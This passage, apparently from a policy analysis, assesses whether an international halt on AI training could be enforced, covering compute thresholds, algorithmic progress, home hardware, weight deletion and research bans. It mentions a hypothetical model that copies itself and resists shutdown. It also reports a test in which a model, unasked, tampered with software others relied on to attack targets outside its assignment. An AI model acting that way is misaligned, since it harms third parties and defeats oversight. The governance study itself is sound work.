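A violator could finish sooner by waiting for better methods. Take a run on 16 H100s that would last 730 days if it started today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, the same run started a year from now would take 243 days and finish on day 608. If it falls by a factor of 60 a year, the run would take 12 days and finish on day 377. So as long as methods keep improving, the slowness of small clusters, which MIRI's design relies on, protects less than the 730-day figure suggests. These calculations assume a constant rate of improvement, which a halt that restricted research might lower.

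### Whether small runs benefit

The formula also assumes that an improvement helps small runs as much as large ones. A method that works only above 10^25 FLOP can cut a requirement from 10^27 to 10^26, but not to 10^22. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that their trend implied a 22,000-fold reduction in required compute over nine years, which they had not observed anywhere in their data. They found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one.

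Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every size, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts until a training run is large. They trained small versions of the language model GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, and added one advance at a time.

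| Invention | What it changes | Their classification | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Records word order by relative position | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way of computing attention | | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
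| Multi-query attention | Saves memory by sharing parts of the network | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some of the others | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means that the method wasted compute. The two compute-dependent methods wasted compute in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one. That change is in the predicted direction, but neither method became useful. The gains from the methods classed as compute-independent also shrank as the model grew, so the two categories are less clear-cut than their names suggest. The two models differ in size by a factor of only about two, so they cannot show much about runs that are millions of times larger.

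For large runs, the team relied on published results. They credit the transformer with a 20- to 50-fold gain and count it as a compute-dependent advance. In his summary, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Josephson (2025) guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain. He expects hardware limits to slow progress but not stop it, because compute-independent advances would continue. He thinks these advances also make it harder to choose a compute threshold.

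In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving by measuring the gains from individual inventions. The inventions they tested gave a gain of less than 10-fold in small models, and even with generous allowances for everything they could not test, the total stayed below 100-fold. The improvements also overlapped, so combining them gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

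They then compared a transformer with an LSTM, the type of network it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a modest target to 29-fold at a harder one. If that trend continues up to 2023 budgets, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching to the transformer cuts the compute needed 352-fold. A further 3.7-fold gain comes from a correction in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making models too large for their training data. The estimated total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a log scale. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that methods improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did.

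Gundlach and colleagues point out that the headline rates also depend on which old method serves as the baseline. They imagine a developer who keeps using the same modern design, a mixture-of-experts transformer, in ever larger training runs. The developer's methods seem to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but show no improvement when measured against ordinary transformers. A historical rate of threefold a year could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how fast requirements will fall from now on.

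The conclusion Gundlach and colleagues reach depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that their LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP and that the paper projects the results about five orders of magnitude further. Gundlach and colleagues add that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. They also say that they ran no experiments on data and did not examine reasoning models.

Even if they are right, hidden clusters could still be large enough to benefit. "Small" in these experiments means far less compute than it does in a treaty. Sixteen H100s perform 10^16 FLOP in less than a second, and they would complete a run at the 2023 budget in under ten days. A legal unmonitored cluster can therefore use the full advantage that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer. It would miss out only on methods that start to help above roughly 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues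 suggest that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, give their largest benefit above 10^23 FLOP, but add that they were useful in smaller models too.

Scher's comparison of two recent models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports this. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall around 40-fold a year. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B took roughly 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would be legal under MIRI's draft if the developer had approval. This is only one pair of models, and the newer one writes out much longer chains of reasoning, so part of the compute saved in training is used when the model runs.

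Better data may explain how such small runs improve so quickly. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. As Epoch AI summarizes his case, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested for the same effect by comparing two changes: switching from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and switching from a 2019 collection of web pages to a 2025 one. On what they call a naive interpretation of the result, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data.

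Earlier measurements found smaller effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another for runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, although the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection. Whether such gains grow with scale is unsettled. But a covert project can copy a good dataset as easily as a training method, and training on text written by a strong model transfers some of the capability gained in a large run. Scale-dependence is therefore a good reason to distrust the higher rates for very small amounts of compute, but only a weak reason to distrust them for runs between MIRI's two thresholds.

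### Sudden jumps

An annual average doesn't show how much compute individual advances saved. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer gave a sevenfold saving, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Other estimates are higher. Sanderson and colleagues put the saving at 20 to 50 times, based on the first transformer paper, in which the transformer matched or beat a rival translation system that had used about 23 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 times for the compute budgets of 2017. The gain from the first reasoning models was smaller than these higher estimates. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on science and mathematics tests, it was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute.

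Large steps are rare. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies regularly find gains of around 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Gundlach and colleagues likewise describe long periods of small refinements between a few big design changes. Under a halt, the average rate could therefore look reassuringly low for years. A 50-fold jump would then equal more than three and a half years of progress at 3 times a year. A model that had needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fit under the Strict Threshold as soon as someone learned the new method.

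The agency might not recognize such a method in time. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an invention whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in small tests, and two of the methods Sanderson and colleagues tried made their smallest model worse. A covert project would also need a large run to learn which methods work at scale. But a state with thousands of hidden chips could do such a run, whereas declared runs would normally stop at 10^24 FLOP.

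## When a home computer would be enough

If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, any fixed limit on training will eventually permit one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, tried to allow for this in March 2023, when he called in *TIME* for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use for training and to lower the cap as methods improved, but he named no starting figure. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a similar arrangement in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Under his plan, an international agency could lower the limit to offset better algorithms, or raise it if developers could guarantee that their systems were safe.

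### From a falling cap to eight chips

By 2025 Yudkowsky also wanted to limit the chips people could own. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) suggest a limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. (The H100 is a GPU, or graphics processing unit.) It would be "illegal to have nine GPUs that powerful in your garage" unless an international authority monitored them. They give eight as an example of a low limit and do not derive it from an estimate of where danger begins. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, contrasts this with the tens of thousands of GPUs in the largest training runs. The reviewer adds that more mainstream AI safety organizations think such policies are impossible to carry out and would wreck the global economy if they were.

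Yudkowsky and Soares defend the low number on the book's website, in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They argue that because nine H100s cost at least $270,000, the limit would hamper only a few people with interesting projects, whereas a limit that was too high could kill everyone. They see no point in working out exactly how large a data center can safely be. This argument weakens as the limit falls. A ban on owning nine H100s affects some laboratories and a few rich hobbyists, but a ban on owning a single gaming card, at about $2,000, would affect millions of households.

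Scher and colleagues argue that if the compute needed for a given capability drops threefold each year, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors watch must drop threefold too, or they lose some assurance. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and about one after two and a half. If the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centers would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues do not know whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they call doing so "certainly not morally desirable" even if it worked. They therefore have no way to enforce a halt at that point and rely on the ban on research to keep the world from reaching it.

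### A countdown with assumed inputs

Nobody can say when that point would come, but a calculation with assumed inputs gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train on the day a halt begins. Grok 4 took that much, but the amount a dangerous model would really need is unknown and could be far higher or lower. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, deliver about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a thousandth of the assumed requirement. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a year of training on those chips would be enough after 6.3 years.

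It would take longer for a home computer to be enough. Nvidia's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, is rated at about 419 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100. The 16-chip cluster is about 75 times as fast as one card, and the card's gap is about 75,000. The table shows how many years would pass before a one-year run would be long enough. The run itself would then take up to another year.

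| Fall in required compute per year | 16 H100s | 8 H100s | 1 H100 | 1 gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 years | 6.9 years | 8.8 years | 10.2 years |
| 6× | 3.9 years | 4.2 years | 5.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 3.0 years | 3.3 years | 4.2 years | 4.9 years |
| 60× | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |

Tightening the limit on clusters gains little time. If governments cut it from 16 chips to eight, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, they gain about seven and a half months at the slowest rate (3× a year) and two months at the fastest (60× a year). Even going from the full cluster to a gaming card adds only about four years at the slowest rate and one year at the fastest.

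The starting figure matters more. Each tenfold increase adds 2.1 years at 3× and about seven months at 60×, and each tenfold decrease subtracts the same amount. At the slowest rate, a gaming card would be enough after 14.4 years if a dangerous model initially needed 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and after six years if it needed 5 × 10^24. Assumptions about the chips make much less difference. Clark (2024) assumes in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that H100s achieve 40 percent of their rated speed, while MIRI assumes 50 percent. Using Clark's figure delays the dates by less than three months at 3×.

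All these rates come from a period of unrestricted research, so the table describes a halt that limited chips but not research on methods. The 60× row is the least plausible for a new kind of model, because it measures how fast developers catch up with an existing one. The rates also have to be extrapolated a long way to reach the scale of a gaming card, which performs about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, and some of the best methods found so far help small runs much less than large ones.

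Memory is also an obstacle. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, compared with 80 on an H100. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, so the card only has room to train a model with about two billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Its owner could train a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, but that would slow the training.

But gaming cards may improve. If training requirements fall threefold each year, a card four times as fast would bring the date forward by 1.3 years. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that future consumer GPUs may be better suited to developing advanced AI. It recommends that American export officials assess each new generation and require licenses for any card highly suited to large AI workloads. Governments could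 apply the same test during a halt, but it wouldn't cover the millions of cards already in people's homes.

If the card did become enough, its owner could train on it for a year without exceeding MIRI's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, below which training needs no approval. The authorities would have to lower that threshold to make the run illegal, and even then they would have no practical way to detect it.

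### How low could the requirement go?

The countdown assumes that the requirement can keep falling until a gaming card can meet it. It might stop before that, but nobody has worked out a minimum. Guesses usually start from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can learn to do science with a limited amount of computation. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, which might be very hard to create. One of his methods gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17.

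Thirty years of human learning lasts about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to roughly 10^24 FLOP, equal to MIRI's Strict Threshold. The estimate ranges from about 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, 16 H100s could train it in about two years at the central estimate, but a gaming card would need about 150 years. The card is a serious possibility only at the bottom of the range, where it would need a year and a half, or if someone finds a method that learns more efficiently than the brain.

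This argument leaves out the brain structure a child inherits, which evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. In a 2020 report, also for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that this took about 10^41 FLOP. Developers could need far more than 10^24 FLOP if they had to repeat much of that process, but they may not have to, since they can study brains and existing AI models. Training might even take less computation than a brain uses to learn, because there is no reason to think evolution found the most efficient way to learn.

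The LessWrong commenter who told MIRI that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence assumes a far more efficient method. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it reaches 10^20 in about 28 hours. A machine would have to become smarter than any human using about a ten-thousandth of the computation a brain performs during a 30-year education. If that is possible, a gaming card could do it in five or six days, and the halt would hold only until someone found the method.

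Cutting training from 5 × 10^26 to 10^20 FLOP would take a five-million-fold saving, and little in the history of AI suggests this is likely. The transformer was the largest single advance of recent years, and the highest estimate of its saving is 77-fold. It would take four advances of that size to reach five million. For very small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of perhaps 20-fold over a decade. Researchers have long tried to copy the brain more closely, but none of their designs has displaced large neural networks with ordinary training. So the chance of finding a method that needs radically less compute is probably low in any one year, but over a halt of several decades it could add up to a serious risk.

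That risk may also be higher than it looks from past experience. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that researchers now have language models to study. Even if nobody could build new ones, people could examine how the existing ones work, learn something about intelligence in general, and use it to invent more efficient algorithms. Earlier researchers had only the brain as a working example, and it is much harder to take apart.

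A halt would remove much of the warning that might otherwise come before someone could train a dangerous model on a home computer. The argument for expecting a warning is that new methods usually work first at large scale and need less compute later. Someone would then train a dangerous model on thousands of chips well before anyone could do so on a gaming card, and the world would have time to react. Under a halt, legal developers couldn't do the large training run that revealed the danger, and a covert project that did one would try to keep the result secret.

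### Running a model takes much less hardware

A home computer could be dangerous just by running a dangerous model that somebody else has trained, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Suppose a model uses 30 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which would keep 16 H100s busy for more than five years. Running the model takes about two operations per weight, or 6 × 10^10 FLOP for each new token, so the same 16 chips could in principle generate about 260,000 tokens a second.

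Real systems are slower because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. But even at 5 percent of the theoretical rate, the cluster could run more than 400 copies of the model at once, each writing 30 tokens a second. If the model could do AI research, the owner of a legal cluster could use these copies as a sizable research staff.

The usual limit on small clusters is memory. The top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on 13 H100s or 32 gaming cards. Together, the 32 gaming cards have less than half the computing power that MIRI's draft allows an unmonitored cluster. Barnett thinks it "very likely" that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on such a cluster.

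A single home computer can't yet hold the largest models, but the memory needed for a given level of ability has been falling too. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, which take about 350 gigabytes to store as 16-bit numbers. The company's stronger gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, runs in 16 gigabytes, half the memory of an RTX 5090. A model that took 10,000 chips to train could therefore reach home computers within a few years of its release, long before anyone could train an equally capable one at home. It would run slowly, which would matter if its most dangerous abilities depended on long reasoning or on many copies working together.

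### Weights that nobody can prove are gone

For these reasons Barnett thinks a halt has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model, even if the developer doesn't plan to release it. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. The developer could offer to delete the model, but inspectors would have to account for every copy left over from training, including the many intermediate versions that developers save in case something goes wrong.

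A tamper-proof log of every copy would help, but it would not prove that all copies had been deleted. Barnett notes that someone might extract weights through a side-channel attack, which reconstructs secret data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Companies usually worry about outsiders doing this, but under a halt the developer itself might want to keep a secret copy, and it has much easier access to the machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

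The fallback is to monitor the use of models as well as their training. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or they could check that chips run only approved models. Either would require governments to gather and watch every cluster large enough to run the dangerous model. Inspectors would also have to watch the developer for signs that someone was taking the weights out of the building, although someone might have taken a copy before they arrived.

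What authorities can still do depends on how far the weights have spread. If the developer has shared them with a limited group, governments might stop further copying, although they could hardly verify this. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop anyone from running the model on a small cluster. The worst case is a model that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a report by the research organization RAND on countermeasures, which include disrupting electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and trying to shut down the global internet. He adds that even these might fail, partly because some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

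### Are existing models still harmless?

MIRI's draft lets people keep using the models that exist when a halt begins, and it leaves small clusters unmonitored. Both choices depend on those models being safe enough. In 2025 MIRI believed the leading models were not yet "dangerous in the relevant sense". Developers' reports from 2026 make that belief harder to hold.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest on its scale. In the 2025 version of its safety rules, OpenAI had defined that level to include a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests of this kind. Those refusals protect people only while OpenAI controls the weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's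 filters.

According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of the simulated runs, the model tampered, without being asked, with software that others relied on in order to attack targets outside its assignment. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

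MIRI's main concern is human extinction, and a cyber rating does not show that a model could cause it. Evidence from other fields is weaker. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

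For a halt, it matters more whether existing models can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, because Barnett also counts models that can do this as catastrophically dangerous. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an outside test, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

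This evidence makes MIRI's premise doubtful for the strongest models of late 2026, though nobody has shown it to be false. If Astra or a similar model counts as dangerous, a covert project could steal the weights or try to match a capability it knows to be possible, without having to discover anything new. The faster rows of the countdown would then become more relevant.

For now, companies keep the weights of these models to themselves, and the best models with public weights are weaker. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it ranked ahead of all other open models. A difference in points does not translate directly into months. But Chinese companies make the leading open models, and Scher and colleagues estimated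 in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if American developers stopped.

If that lag still holds and applies to cyber skills, a model like Astra could be available for anyone to download by about spring 2027. Its developer might not release it, or might remove some of its abilities first. A halt that began before then would probably prevent such a model from being trained, since the leading open models have needed more than 10^24 FLOP. If the halt began later, those enforcing it would have to deal with copies on thousands of private machines.

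## Whether research bans and compute caps would slow algorithmic progress

The estimate of how soon a home computer could become dangerous assumed that researchers would keep improving their methods during a halt. MIRI's draft agreement would make that research illegal. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, so a long halt depends heavily on this ban. How well the ban works depends on how many people and chips the research takes, and on how soon AI systems can do the research without people.

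### What the ban would cover

Article VIII of the draft restricts training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also restricts methods for training outside monitored data centers, the design of more efficient AI chips, and advances in making them. The agency that runs the agreement would classify this research as either "controlled", which governments would monitor, or "prohibited", which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

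The wording leaves a gap for small improvements. It covers methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce compute, but much ordinary progress consists of gains of around 1.2-fold. One such gain isn't dramatic, but ten together cut the compute needed about sixfold. A stricter version, *Article VIII* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or more efficient. It also restricts training methods suited to consumer hardware and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The broader wording closes the gap, but it could outlaw work that only made models cheaper to run.

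Inspectors would use the draft's list of approved training methods to enforce the ban in declared data centers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains why this would help even against covert projects. A group with a few hidden chips might invent a better method and then want a large data center to apply it. If it used a declared one, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method. The check would not help if the group had enough hidden chips to train the model without a declared data center.

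Inspectors would find better training data harder to recognize than a new algorithm. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-written text the data contains or which subjects it covers, but methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use. This could be a serious weakness, since better data may explain much of the recent progress.

### How many people could do the research?

Under Article IX, each government would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighboring fields and punish those who broke the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. All this is much easier if few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues put the number at thousands or tens of thousands, based on these rough counts:

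| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Scher and colleagues based the figure of 5,000 on the contributor lists for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which add up to 2,708 names. They then raised the total to allow for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that publish too little for their contributors to be counted. The figure of "hundreds" has weaker support. For it, they cite an interview in which David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model.

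These lists show who was doing the work in 2025, but more people may be able to do it. A covert researcher would be looking for a better method on a few chips, which takes different skills from running a giant training project. The number of conference attendees is probably a better guide to how many people have those skills than the number of company staff. The attendee count would also be out of date after a decade, because students could learn the basics from papers that are already public.

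Most of these people would probably obey the law, and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

### How much compute past inventions took

Researchers who ignored the ban would still need chips for their experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute such experiments have taken. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the estimated compute for every model trained in the original paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia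 P100 chips. Sixteen H100s could now repeat that work in under an hour.

Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Most of these nine do the same mathematics faster, so a researcher can test them without training a whole model. The table shows how many of the 36 stayed below various compute caps, based on a count from the study's appendix.

| Cap on total compute | Innovations below the cap | Share |
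|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 | 39% |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 50% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 67% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 81% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 100% |

If no researcher had been able to use more than eight H100s, about half the innovations would still have been possible. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

MIRI's limits would block even fewer experiments than the table suggests. They apply to each training run separately, but Barnett added up the compute from all the runs in a paper, so some innovations above 10^22 FLOP may have used only runs below it. The innovation that used the most compute, a method that trains a model to predict several words at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about nine months. Of the 23 innovations for which Barnett could estimate the hardware, eight used more than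 the equivalent of 16 H100s at once. But these were mostly techniques for training on many chips, which are of little use to someone who has only a few.

The list also suggests that governments would have to monitor more people than the staff of AI companies, because seven of the 36 innovations came from universities.

Barnett's totals leave out a lot of compute, including failed experiments, unpublished preliminary work and most of the later testing that shows whether a method still works in large models. Scher cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who said that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. Barnett's study also excludes post-training and whatever closed companies have kept secret. But the researchers behind these papers had plenty of chips and little reason to economize. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising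 ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

The half of the innovations that used less than 10^21 FLOP are also mostly older. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, compute use rose about 2.5-fold a year, and seven of the eight from 2024 used more than 10^22 FLOP. Barnett projects that if the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation in this group will use 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress. The trend may partly reflect how much compute researchers had, so a cap at the 2028 median would not necessarily block half of all new ideas.

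### How much less compute would slow research

A method that is possible under a cap may still take much longer to find, because researchers with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Barnett's count doesn't measure this delay. A simple formula from discussions among AI forecasters does:

research speed = labor^0.5 × compute^0.5,

where labor stands for how fast the researchers themselves work. If the researchers stay the same and compute falls fivefold, research slows by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. Survey answers suggest an exponent for compute of about 0.43, which gives a factor of 2.0. A fivefold cut therefore roughly halves the pace.

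A covert project would face a larger cut. If it had 1,000 H100s and a leading company had 100,000, under the formula its research would be ten times slower than the company's, even with equally good people. The table shows how long the compute needed for a given capability would take to fall a hundredfold, which is the gap between MIRI's two training thresholds. It starts from three of the estimated rates of unrestricted progress.

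| Pace of research | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| Half (5 times less compute) | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |
| One-tenth (100 times less compute) | 42 years | 20 years | 11 years |

The bottom row is much less certain than the middle one, because the forecasters' exponents apply to modest changes from present conditions. The bottom row also assumes that the project discovers everything itself, and a project that could steal methods or copy published ones would move faster. Still, a slowdown of this size would matter a great deal, and a ban that drove away most researchers would slow progress further.

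Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect compute to matter even more. In their model, algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A measures how good the algorithms are, E is the compute available for experiments, λ is the payoff from more experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of A is proportional to the growth rate of E. If the growth of experimental compute halves, algorithmic progress halves too.

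If experimental compute stopped growing altogether, the equation would give

A(t) = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β),

with A set to 1 at the start and g as the initial growth rate. Progress would continue but become steadily slower. Starting from a threefold improvement a year (g ≈ 1.1), a hundredfold gain would take 16 years if β were 0.5 and 90 years if β were 1, instead of 4.2 years. These values of β are only illustrations. The model also assumes that experiments are the only bottleneck, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. They tested how training compute affects capability in two families of models, and that doesn't show whether experiments limit the discovery of new methods.

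Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to expect a slowdown. They suggest that growth in training compute may explain most of the measured progress, since the largest gains they found grow with the size of the training run. If so, a cap on training would end part of that progress immediately, because developers would no longer reach the scales at which known methods save the most compute. A cap would not stop a covert project from finding methods that work well on small clusters.

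The start date of a halt also matters. In one forecasting model, AI systems take over all coding work in 2030 if compute keeps growing. Stopping growth at the start of 2027 delays that to 2039, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it by only about a year, to March 2031. By 2029 the world has far more chips, and researchers in the model keep using them. A halt that also took those chips away from research would delay progress longer, provided governments could find them.

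### Checking for secret research

Governments would need evidence that their rivals were obeying the ban too. Scher lists 28 ways to get it, from automated code review to sting operations and lie detectors. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs and interviews with researchers as highly feasible within a year. The draft agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and governments could add financial rewards. Scher cites an American program for reporting financial crimes, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

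Small experiments would be very hard to detect. Scher calls a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable", and Barnett's study suggests that about half the algorithmic innovations it examined needed no more than that. A lone academic with such a cluster would probably make slow progress, but a government could hire a full team, give it more chips and keep the work inside a military site.

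Barnett points out that a government with no secret program cannot prove it has none if it refuses to open its classified sites. He sees some hope in the small number of top researchers, since rivals might notice if several disappeared into government work. Scher and colleagues also expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort, but they concede that a project to develop a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

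The draft lets governments request short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country, but every inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives governments no such right of refusal, though Scher notes that no member has ever used its challenge inspections. Because of this veto, an American or Chinese research program could stay hidden unless someone inside talked or a foreign intelligence service found it. The other government could treat a blocked inspection as a sign of guilt, but it would not know how far the research had progressed.

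### AI systems that do the research

Interviews, employment checks and whistleblower rewards depend on people doing the research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI substantially by themselves. Since then, AI companies have automated more of their own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

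None of this shows that AI can yet replace a research team. Both companies measured their own systems, and writing code is only part of research. OpenAI said people still direct the work and set its priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The rejected results in Kirgis and colleagues' test suggest that agents cannot yet handle whole research questions. So a covert project in late 2026 would still need some capable people, though probably fewer than a year earlier.

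Scher expects that a covert project would need only compute if AI systems could do all the work. It would have no staff to interview and few people who might disclose it. He adds that governments could monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people would raise. But users might disguise forbidden research, and this monitoring would not cover hidden chips.

Full automation would also make research depend more on chips, because the same chips would have to run both the experiments and the AI researchers. The forecasters' formula can account for this through its labor term, which raises the exponent for compute from 0.5 to about 0.75. The increase is only 0.25 because halving the number of AI researchers matters less than halving their speed. A fivefold cut in compute would then slow research by a factor of about 3.3 (5^0.75), compared with 2.2 when the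 researchers are human. A project with 1,000 chips would be about 32 times slower than a fully automated company with 100,000, but it could still be dangerous, because that company might be much faster than any today.

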